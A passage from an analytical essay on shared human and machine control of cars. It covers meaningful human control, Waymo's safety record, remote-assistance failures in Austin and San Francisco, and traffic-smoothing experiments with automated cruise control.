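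The Act trades responsibility much as a Level 3 car trades control. This makes it clear whom to prosecute, but only if the moment of transfer is clear, and cooperative steering blurs that moment. If a driver pushed lightly on the wheel while an authorized system was also steering, a court might have to decide whether a person was controlling the car.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer an account in which several people can have control at once. Their 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, develops an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to Liu and Xu.

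Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they own. A man who drives to work because he has a meeting, and would stay at home if the meeting were canceled, meets the first condition. The 2018 paper adapts these ideas into two conditions for an automated system:

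- *Tracking*: the system's behavior responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

Neither condition requires anyone to touch the steering wheel. The relevant people may include the driver, engineers, and lawmakers, who want cars to stop at stop signs. George and colleagues tested drivers' experience of meaningful human control in a simulator. They distinguish the driver's *proximal* reasons, such as wanting to pass a motorcycle, from the *distal* reasons of people further removed from the driving. A car could respond to both by passing when the driver chooses, except where passing is illegal.

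McGee's car did badly on tracking. It responded to the pressure on the accelerator, as Tesla argued in its defense, but McGee did not want to drive through an intersection into a parked car. A system can follow a person's input perfectly and still fail to respond to their reasons. The car also detected a stop sign, which expresses the road authority's reasons, but did not respond to it.

Tracing is harder to judge. McGee knew that he was responsible but misunderstood what the car would do. Engineers at Tesla presumably understood the car better, and the company had a record of McGee's misuse, so one can trace the crash to people at Tesla without excusing McGee. If most Tesla and GM owners do not know what their lane centering does when they steer, as the IIHS survey suggests, they can hardly meet the condition's requirement to understand the system.

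This account supports Hancock's claim that control need not be zero-sum, but it does so by redefining control. A passenger asleep in a well-designed car might be part of a system under meaningful human control without personally having any control over it. The conditions also leave open whose reasons should prevail when they conflict, such as when a driver wants to exceed the speed limit. Liu and Xu report that "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition, and that the United States has criticized the term as subjective and ambiguous. The Miami jury could not have used either condition to determine whether Tesla's share of the blame should be 33 percent or 60 percent.

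### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failures despite having had only limited control over what happened. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense.

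One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused crew put the plane into a stall and did not recover. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots. Elish also points to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in a situation they did not understand.

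Partial automation can create a moral crumple zone, since the driver remains responsible for steering that the system usually does. A carmaker can make this worse if its marketing encourages people to rely on the system and it then points to the manual after a crash. Meaningful human control offers a partial safeguard, because its tracing condition requires that the driver was able to understand the system, beyond being named as the responsible person.

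McGee is not a clear example of a driver in a moral crumple zone, because he had his foot on the accelerator and 11 seconds in which he could have seen the intersection, and the jury still put a third of the blame on Tesla. The idea better fits the simulator drivers who could not overpower a strong motor when it steered into oncoming traffic. In a Level 2 car on a real road, they would still have been responsible for supervising it.

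## Taxis with no driver

Nobody in a driverless taxi has to supervise the steering or be ready to take over. The rider has no momentary control, which makes the taxi the clearest case of a surrogate. The leading American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Waymo began as Google's self-driving project. In 2012 Google lent employees cars that steered themselves on highways, told them to keep watching the road, and filmed them. One employee turned around at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the cameras had also recorded people napping and putting on makeup. Drivers who had lost track of the traffic found it hard to take over, so the company decided to build only cars that would never need a customer's help. It still puts trained specialists behind the wheel when it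 tests a new vehicle.

By October 2026, Waymo operated in 15 American cities. It provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In September 2026, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

### The safety record

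Waymo's latest safety update covers 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through June 2026. The company counts crashes that involve its cars, whoever was at fault. It estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, using human crash rates for surface streets. The table shows these results beside those of an earlier study that Waymo prepared for the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

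| Type of crash | Reduction over 56.7 million miles | Reduction over 270 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | – | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | – | 95% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 92% | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 82% | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 82% | 82% |
| Injury crash at an intersection | 96% | – |

The 82 percent reduction in injury crashes amounts to 841 fewer crashes. That implies about 185 crashes where 1,026 were expected, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8. With counts this large, chance cannot explain the difference.

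The evidence on the worst crashes is weaker. Up to March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, a 94 percent reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82 to 99 percent. At the national rate that Hancock quotes, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 270 million miles, so the record is still too short to show how much Waymo reduces fatal crashes. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised this problem and have also noted that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

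Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Hubbard finds that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, whereas an ordinary car always has at least a driver who could be hurt. Some of the reduction in injuries may therefore come from having nobody inside. But empty cars cannot explain the result for pedestrians, or the 82 percent reduction in crashes that set off an airbag.

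A rider might also prefer to know the risk per mile with a passenger. If each of those miles requires another mile without one, the injury crash rate doubles from 18 to 36 percent of the human rate, which is still a 64 percent reduction. The result would be the same if Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate were twice the true rate.

Waymo makes these comparisons itself, but it must report crashes to the federal regulator, so outsiders can check part of the data. A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25 million miles and found 92 percent fewer claims for injuries and 88 percent fewer for property damage than for human drivers. Compared with newer cars, many of which have emergency braking, the reductions were 90 and 86 percent. Swiss Re was not an independent auditor, but claims are a useful check because people outside Waymo file them.

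Crash counts leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In Austin, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to pick up children. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, makes a rough estimate in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that their record on this violation was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

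### What happens when a car asks for help

Waymo employs people who help its cars from a distance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the service does not rely on remote drivers. In February 2026 the company described the process in more detail in a letter to Senator Edward Markey:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual obstacle, and sends a question.
2. Software assigns the question to an available agent with the right certification. The agent has not been watching that car beforehand.
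3. The car keeps control in the meantime, and usually resolves the question before anyone answers.
4. Otherwise the agent answers or suggests a path, typically within seconds.
5. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect, and can delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and may help a different car next.

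Agents cannot steer, accelerate or brake, and they play no part in avoiding sudden collisions. A more senior team in the United States deals with crashes, police and towing. That team also has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, described a crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car traveling at 17 miles per hour braked but struck a student, who had minor injuries. An agent in Michigan became involved only after the impact, calling 911 and later directing the car to the curb.

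Other companies set different limits on what remote staff can do. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, says that its staff can only give advice and that a truck will find a safe way to stop if nobody answers. Tesla lets remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

In February, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Half of the agents were in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

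The staffing does limit how involved the agents can be. Seventy people working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week. Even without pausing, the agents could spend at most 1 minute and 46 seconds on each ride, on average. They therefore cannot be secretly driving the cars, but they have enough time to make several important decisions.

### A wrong answer in Austin

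One such decision went wrong on January 12, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended, and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

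Here the automation began with the right action and a person made it worse, just as drivers in the emergency steering experiment interfered with a correct swerve. The agent never touched the controls, but had control by Liu and Xu's test because the agent's choice affected the outcome.

Markey's office says the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car's ability to reject bad advice may depend on the kind of mistake. Its sensors can show that a path suggested by an agent would hit a cyclist, but the car has less basis for rejecting an agent's answer when it requests help because its own reading of the scene is uncertain.

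The report also discusses whether the agent held an American driver's license and whether a slow connection was to blame. Waymo's staff in the Philippines hold Philippine licenses, but this agent was in Michigan. The typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for American centers and 250 for those abroad, a difference that is unlikely to matter much for a question about a parked bus.

A month before the incident, Waymo told regulators it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. A company can update a whole fleet far faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 drivers, but this update did not prevent the mistake.

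### The blackout in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's filing with state regulators, the cars wait for a reply, and 829 of them were operating in the affected area that day.

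The cars successfully passed more than 7,000 dark signals. But according to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director later testified that more of them sent requests for confirmation as the blackout continued into the evening, and that these requests overloaded the system.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the agents can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive. After only ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help must wait two minutes. Each waiting car may also block others, which creates more confusing situations and more requests. Human drivers would also have made mistakes at the dark intersections, but they would not all have been waiting for the same 70 people.

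Waymo cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during the outage, according to company data that city officials cited in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. That is about two stops for every Waymo car in the area. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

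The emergency services had trouble reaching Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes a case where emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie could text Waymo's chief executive directly, and did so five times in three hours. At 5:46 p.m., he reported that a car was blocking a fire truck. Waymo suspended service at 6 p.m., but Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) suggests that the mayor did not learn this immediately.

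Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman, who called this an "operational management failure" that did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. But the software's caution contributed to the problem, because stopping protects a car's passengers but doesn't help a patient in an ambulance behind it. Stanford CIS, an internet law center, adds that some robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing them may have required moving the cars in a particular order, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately.

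Waymo eventually ordered the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It promised an update that would let them cross dark intersections more decisively, Smart Cities Dive reports. The update should reduce the number of questions the cars send to people, but it would also remove a human check.

### Who can give a driverless car orders

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
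|---|---|---|
| Rider | Choose or change the destination, ask the car to pull over, call support | Cannot drive, and can travel only where the service operates |
| Remote agent | Answer questions and suggest paths | The car must ask first and can refuse |
| Police and fire crews | Ask Waymo to move a car, or move it themselves | May not reach anyone in time |
| City government | Ask for help and hold hearings | Does not issue the permits |
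| State regulators | Grant, restrict or revoke permits | Cannot clear an intersection |
| Waymo's managers | Stop, recall or update the whole fleet | Need to know what is happening on the street |

A police officer can shout at a human driver to move. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, a deputy fire chief says that when a Waymo car stalls, firefighters can call the company for remote help, but its agents sometimes cannot move the car. The firefighters then have to move it themselves. Officials on the street have therefore lost some control over individual vehicles.

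Waymo's managers have gained a kind of control that nobody had before, because they can make a whole fleet pull over at once. No mayor could expect 829 human drivers to all obey such an order. If emergency services could give these orders through the company, the city would gain control too.

A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires operators to maintain a dedicated phone line for emergency services. When officials send an electronic order to clear an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Police, who had no driver to ticket, can now issue the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

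Such an order helps only if the cars can still move. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars stuck in San Francisco gridlock over the July 4 holiday ran out of battery power and blocked traffic for hours. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused service in the city again in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

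Robotaxi riders have less to do than the driver of a Level 2 car, but they still have to respond sometimes. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger who dozed off and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door. Sleeping is harmless in a car that needs no supervision, but nobody outside can easily tell a sleeping passenger from an unconscious one, whereas a human taxi driver could turn around and check.

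### People who cannot drive

People who cannot drive have no momentary control to lose, so a driverless taxi can increase their strategic control without taking anything away. When the service opened to everyone in Houston, Raul Gallegos of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas said it meant better independence for blind riders, and that their guide dogs would be welcome in the cars. Human drivers do not always accept these dogs, and in 2025 the US Justice Department sued Uber, alleging that its drivers routinely refused passengers with service dogs. The head of Epilepsy Foundation Texas made a point similar to Gallegos's about people whose medical conditions limit their driving.

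Waymo published both statements in its announcements, and the epilepsy foundation is a partner of the company. The statements are good evidence of what these groups want from driverless taxis, but not of how much more their members travel.

Other evidence is indirect. In 2016, before any large service existed, Corey Harper and colleagues projected unmet demand for travel. They estimated that automated cars could increase travel by light vehicles in the US by up to 14 percent if they removed the barriers facing non-drivers, older people and people with certain medical conditions. Sherrilene Classen and colleagues at the University of Florida found that about a hundred older drivers had better opinions of the technology after riding in an automated shuttle and a driving simulator. Neither study measured whether people make more trips once driverless taxis arrive in their city, which would be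 the best test of a gain in strategic control.

Teenagers benefit too, since in Nashville those aged 13 to 17 can ride alone within a 50-square-mile area if their account is linked to a parent's. Waymo also reports that access to its cars halved the share of young summer interns who felt stressed about commuting, from 86 to 43 percent. It mentions no comparison group in its summary, so any reliable rides might have helped as much.

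Removing the driver can also remove help that some passengers need. A human driver can lower a ramp, secure a wheelchair or walk someone to the door. In 2025 Waymo still sent a vehicle with a human driver to riders who needed a ramp.

This new independence also depends on a company. When Waymo suspends service, a rider with a license can still drive another day, but a blind rider loses that independence. Service could also end permanently, as it did when General Motors closed its robotaxi business, Cruise, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023 and regulators withdrew its permit. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Hong reports, though outside investors and lenders are still funding its expansion.

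### Is shared control only a stage?

If automation alone has far fewer crashes than human drivers, researchers working on shared steering may be improving something that will soon be obsolete. This is essentially de Winter's objection, and Waymo's record makes it much stronger than it was at the time of the Delft debate. Waymo compiled that record on city streets, where Petermeijer expected people to drive manually, and the reduction in injuries is too large to be explained entirely by possible flaws in the comparison.

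The record is not a direct comparison of automation with shared control, though. Waymo's benchmark is an average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or texting. A fairer comparison would be with an attentive driver in a car that assists them well. Swiss Re's comparison with newer cars comes closest, and Waymo did nearly as well in it as against the average driver, but many of the people driving those newer cars were presumably inattentive too.

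Defenders of human control can reply that removing the driver only moves that control elsewhere. Two incidents support them. In Austin, a remote agent's answer sent a car past a school bus, and in San Francisco, cars sat in intersections because nobody had answered. But someone who occasionally answers a question has a very different kind of control from someone holding a steering wheel, so the reply is a reason to care about staffing, phone lines and permits, not to put a driver back in the taxi.

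Remote assistance may be temporary, as Waymo says that better software has greatly reduced the number of requests per mile. But in a blackout, a large part of the fleet may still need help within the same hour. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked the same regulator to investigate how the industry uses remote staff.

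Even if driverless taxis are the better design, they will not replace ordinary cars soon. In February 2026, Waymo's fleet was covering about 4 million miles a week, or one in 15,000 of the roughly 60 billion miles Americans drive weekly. If Waymo's mileage grew a hundredfold and no other company ran a driverless service, people would still be driving more than 99 percent of the miles, with whatever help their cars gave them.

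## Traffic as a whole: a few automated cars among many drivers

People will drive most of the miles for years to come, so automated cars will mostly share the road with ordinary ones. Hancock argues that the zero-sum premise fails when we consider transport as a whole, but never explains how, and cites in support a two-page conference paper from 2009, Gadsden and Habibi's *The Future of Automobiles*. The paper describes "cognitive cars" that would monitor themselves, nearby cars and traffic conditions, and adjust their driving to improve safety, fuel use and traffic flow.

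Parts of the paper concern cooperation with a driver. In its diagram of a driver-assistance system, the driver's wishes are an input alongside the sensor data. It also describes a system that estimates whether the situation calls for braking and whether the driver is about to brake. But much of the paper is about managing power in hybrid cars, and it does not discuss whether control is zero-sum. Its ultimate goal, an autonomous driving network with no accidents, is closer to a surrogate than to a team-mate. Gadsden and Habibi's paper therefore supports the idea that cars could respond to drivers and to one another, but not the claim that everyone's control would grow. Research on traffic jams offers a mechanism that could support that claim.

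### Jams with no obstacle

Dense traffic can stop even when there is no crash, merge or hill. Engineers call these jams stop-and-go waves, and they result from the way people follow one another. A simple model, which Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) include in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, gives each driver's acceleration as:

acceleration = α[V(s) − v]

Here v is the driver's speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, and V(s) is the speed the driver wants at that gap. α is how quickly the driver corrects a difference between v and V(s).

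On a long road, evenly spaced traffic stays smooth in this model only if α is more than twice the slope of V. If each extra meter of gap in dense traffic makes people want to drive 0.6 meters per second faster, α must exceed 1.2 per second. Drivers would then have to correct nearly two-thirds of any difference between their actual and desired speeds in about 0.8 seconds, which is faster than most people do. On an open road, an extra meter hardly affects the speed anyone wants, so the slope is close to zero and small disturbances die out.

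When drivers correct too slowly, each one has to brake a little harder than the car ahead. If each driver slows by 10 percent more than the one in front, a drop of 1 kilometer per hour becomes 6.7 after 20 cars and 45 after 40. In traffic moving at 45 kilometers per hour, the fortieth car stops. The jam then moves backward along the road as cars leave the front and others join the rear.

One car can interrupt this process by driving at the average speed of the traffic. It lets a gap open when the car ahead speeds up, then closes that gap instead of braking when the car ahead slows down. Suppose it passes on only a tenth of any drop in speed. After 20 ordinary drivers, it would cut the drop from 6.7 kilometers per hour to 0.67, less than the original disturbance. With 40 ordinary drivers between such cars, a drop of 4.5 would remain, and the wave would keep growing. In this invented example,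 roughly one car in 20 is enough.

### One controlled car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. They put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 meters around, copying a Japanese experiment that had produced waves with no obstacle. The researchers told the drivers, who were university employees, to drive as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth the traffic themselves.

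One car could control its own speed while a trained driver steered. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) calls it a Level 2 car, but a system that controls only speed is Level 1 on the SAE scale.

In Experiment A, an outside observer chose a target speed, and the computer held it whenever the gap to the car ahead was safe. If both cars were moving at the same speed, the computer began to slow down at a gap of 6 meters and commanded a stop at 4.5 meters. If the controlled car was closing in at 3 meters per second, those distances grew to 15 and 7.5 meters. In Experiment B, the trained driver followed a similar rule by hand. In Experiment C, the computer estimated the traffic's average speed from the controlled car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds, so it needed no observer.

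The table compares traffic with a wave and no smoothing to the best period with smoothing. Figures cover all the cars.

| Measure | A: computer and observer | B: trained driver | C: computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (liters per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
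| Flow (cars per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

In Experiment A, the controlled car's best target speed was 7.5 meters per second. At 8 meters per second, the target was faster than the traffic, and the wave came back.

The evidence for less braking and lower fuel use is much better than that for faster travel. Flow fell slightly in Experiment C. In Experiment A, it rose to 2,133 cars per hour after the researchers switched the controller off, higher than in any period with the controller on. Each experiment was also a single run of less than ten minutes, on a track where nobody could change lanes.

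Experiment B shows that a person can, with practice, smooth traffic without automation, although this driver needed an observer to supply the target speed. Automation could make such driving common, because few commuters would calculate the average speed of the traffic and stick to it every day.

The ring experiment also shows that automation can help drivers without being their team-mate, two ideas that Hancock combines. A computer in one car improved driving for about 20 other people, but Stern and colleagues say that the automated controller and the human drivers "do not work cooperatively". They say that the controller counteracts people's tendency to make traffic unstable.

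### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

CIRCLES, a consortium of universities and carmakers, tried the idea on a highway near Nashville in November 2022. It hired more than 150 drivers, including students, security guards and delivery drivers, to drive 100 modified cars through the morning rush hour. It assigned each driver a route and a lane, and told them to use a special cruise control whenever they were in that lane.

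Lee and colleagues describe how that cruise control worked in 97 of the cars:

1. A central server combined commercial traffic data, about three minutes old, with the speed and position that each test car sent every second.
2. The server calculated a target speed for each stretch of road and sent it to the cars.
3. A small computer in each car chose a speed setting and one of three following gaps, of roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds.
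4. The computer entered these settings by electronically imitating presses of the buttons on the steering wheel. The car's ordinary cruise control did the rest.

The speed setting could range from 15 miles per hour below the car's recent average speed to 5 above it. Engineers trained the in-car software by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. The score penalized hard acceleration, departures from the target speed, unsuitable gaps and the average fuel use of the simulated vehicles, so the software was trained to reduce other drivers' fuel use as well as its own driver's.

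To measure the effects, 276 cameras tracked every vehicle on a four-mile section. On November 16, the special cruise control was on only 38 percent of the time. The next day its use rose to 78 percent, because drivers were more comfortable with it and the cars received traffic information more reliably.

Lee and colleagues say only that the test cars may have made traffic more efficient, and that they did not expect so few cars to remove every wave. On November 16, a large patch of high fuel use appeared at a time and place where all the nearby test cars had the system off. No patch of that size appeared the next day. In another case, two cars with the system on weakened a wave, which grew again as four cars with it off drove through, then weakened when more cars with it on arrived. But the researchers chose these episodes afterward, and traffic varies from day to day.

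Other accounts are more confident. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page says the experiment demonstrated that controlling about 5 percent of traffic can smooth waves and cut fuel use for all vehicles. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley team, gives energy savings of 15 to 20 percent around the controlled cars, not across the whole highway. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* that a single controlled car in one of the highway's four lanes reduced swings in speed, a result closer to the one on the ring.

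The main journal articles on the test came out in February 2025. One of them, *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, presents a roadmap for large experiments in live traffic. A stronger test of the effect would be to switch the system on and off at random times and compare the traffic behind the cars with it on and off.

Ordinary cruise control may do the opposite of what CIRCLES intended. In 2020, George Gunter and colleagues studied adaptive cruise control in seven car models from 2018 and found that all of them would amplify a disturbance as it passed down a line of cars. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) compares human drivers with a model of commercial cruise control, using lines of 25 vehicles behind the same leader, and attributes extra fuel use and emissions to the automated followers. The automated cars in that comparison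 all had identical settings, unlike cars in real traffic, but the two studies suggest that more automation doesn't necessarily mean smoother traffic. The effect depends on the rule the cars follow, and carmakers have designed theirs mainly for safety and comfort.

### What each driver gives up and gets

| Who | Gives up | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| Driver of a smoothing car | Choice of speed and gap while the system is on | Less work with the pedals, and probably lower fuel use |
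| Drivers behind | No control over their own cars, though they may dislike following someone who leaves a gap | Less braking and lower fuel use |
| Drivers in the next lane | Nothing | A gap to move into |
| Operators of the central server | Nothing | Influence over traffic, and data about it |

According to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), the benefits apply to every vehicle on the road, not only the automated ones. But the designers did not expect smoothing traffic to save much time. When they compared controllers in simulated traffic waves, they looked for better fuel economy with no change in average speed.

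The driver of the smoothing car bears most of the inconvenience. At 60 miles per hour, a gap of 2 seconds is about 21 meters longer than one of 1.2 seconds, which is room for another car. Each car that cuts in delays the driver by about two seconds, so letting in ten would add about 20 seconds to the trip. That delay is small, but the driver accepts it mostly for the benefit of strangers. The Nashville drivers were paid to take part, but ordinary motorists might switch the system off and hope that someone else leaves the gap.

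### Choosing a road and choosing a journey time

Route choice creates a similar conflict between what suits one driver and what suits everyone. In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, two roads connect the same towns. The long road always takes one hour. The short road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do.

If everyone chooses freely, everyone takes the short road, because it never takes longer than the other. But then x is 1, and the average journey takes a full hour. If a planner instead sends a fraction x along the short road, the average is:

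x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = x² − x + 1

The average travel time is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take 60, for an average of 45 minutes.

Under free choice, each driver has full control over their route but almost none over their journey time, because either road takes an hour. With the planner, nobody's journey is longer than before and half the drivers save 30 minutes, so the change is not zero-sum in time. But places on the short road are limited. Drivers on the long road could cut their journey nearly in half by switching, so the arrangement works only if something stops them.

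| Arrangement | Short road | Long road | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 60 minutes | Nobody uses it | 60 minutes |
| Planner sends 5% to the long road | 57 minutes | 60 minutes | about 57 minutes |
| Planner sends 50% to the long road | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |

The middle row resembles traffic with a few automated cars among many drivers. The 5 percent who follow the planner's instructions save everyone else three minutes but gain nothing themselves. It would be fairer if drivers alternated roads each day, since all of them would then average 45 minutes.

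A toll could preserve free choice. If using the short road cost as much as drivers think 30 minutes is worth, half of them would choose each road without being ordered to. But the toll would cancel out the value of the time saved on the short road, so the whole gain would go to whoever collected the toll, unless they returned the money to the drivers.

Real road networks usually have less to gain. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that when travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic, letting drivers choose their own routes makes the average journey at most a third longer than it would be under the best assignment of routes. Pigou's example reaches that limit. Travel times on crowded roads can rise more steeply, though, and then the limit doesn't apply.

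### Has the subject changed?

A skeptic can object that these examples don't refute the zero-sum premise, because they concern traffic and the premise was about how a driver and a machine divide control of one car. The driver of the smoothing car on the ring still lost the pedals to the computer, however well the other 20 cars moved. The argument equivocates by using "control" to mean both steering a car and influencing traffic.

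The objection succeeds against the narrow premise about shares of input, which Hancock largely concedes anyway. It is less successful against the broader belief that people must lose whatever control automation gains. We can test that belief by following one person with one goal, such as a driver five cars behind the smoothing car who wants to hold a steady speed. During a wave, that driver had to brake hard about nine times per kilometer, compared with about once every eight kilometers with the best controller. The driver's car and pedals were the same, but a steady foot now produced a steady speed. The driver gained a modest amount of momentary control, but still could not go faster than the car in front.

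Applying the same test to route assignment gives a different result. A driver whom the planner sends to the short road arrives sooner but has not gained control over the journey, because someone else chose the road. The group, however, has gained power. Separate drivers are stuck at an average of 60 minutes, but a group that can enforce a rule can choose any average down to 45. This supports Hancock if the drivers set the rule themselves, but if a company or road authority sets it, the extra control belongs to that company or authority.

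### Who would run the system?

A second objection is that the system that makes joint gains possible could also take control from drivers as a group and give it to its operators. Hancock's own article describes future cars that come programmed with their owners' usual destinations and treat any departure from the routine as an exception. Hancock compares these cars to video surveillance, which already constrains what people do, and warns that they will greatly limit human freedom "without careful political legislation".

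How much a system has to know depends on what it does:

| System | What it must know |
|---|---|
| Smoothing by one car (Experiment C) | The car's own speed and the gap ahead |
| Smoothing with a central server (Nashville) | Each test car's speed, position and identity every second, plus general traffic speeds |
| Toll on one road | Which cars used the road, or only that each one paid |
| Assigned routes | Where each car is going, and whether it obeyed |

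Hancock's fear that the system must know every origin and destination is therefore reasonable for assigned routes, but much less so for smoothing traffic. A carmaker could add the rule from Experiment C to its cruise control without collecting any data. However, smoothing was weaker in Experiment C than in Experiment A, so protecting privacy may use more fuel.

Measuring how automated cars affect traffic can intrude on other drivers more than the cars themselves do. The cameras near Nashville recorded everyone who drove past, including people who had never heard of the experiment. Under the site's privacy policy, only its administrators can see the raw footage. This protects drivers while the policy lasts, but they did not write it and cannot easily avoid the cameras.

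Operators would also decide what the system is for. Road authorities already influence traffic with speed-limit signs and ramp signals, but drivers can see these, and everyone passing a sign gets the same instruction. A server can send each car a different speed. The Nashville server was designed to make traffic flow efficiently, but Lee and colleagues point out that their framework would work with any other objective. The same equipment could save fuel, keep traffic out of a neighborhood or give paying customers a faster trip, and a driver following a slow car could not tell which purpose it served.
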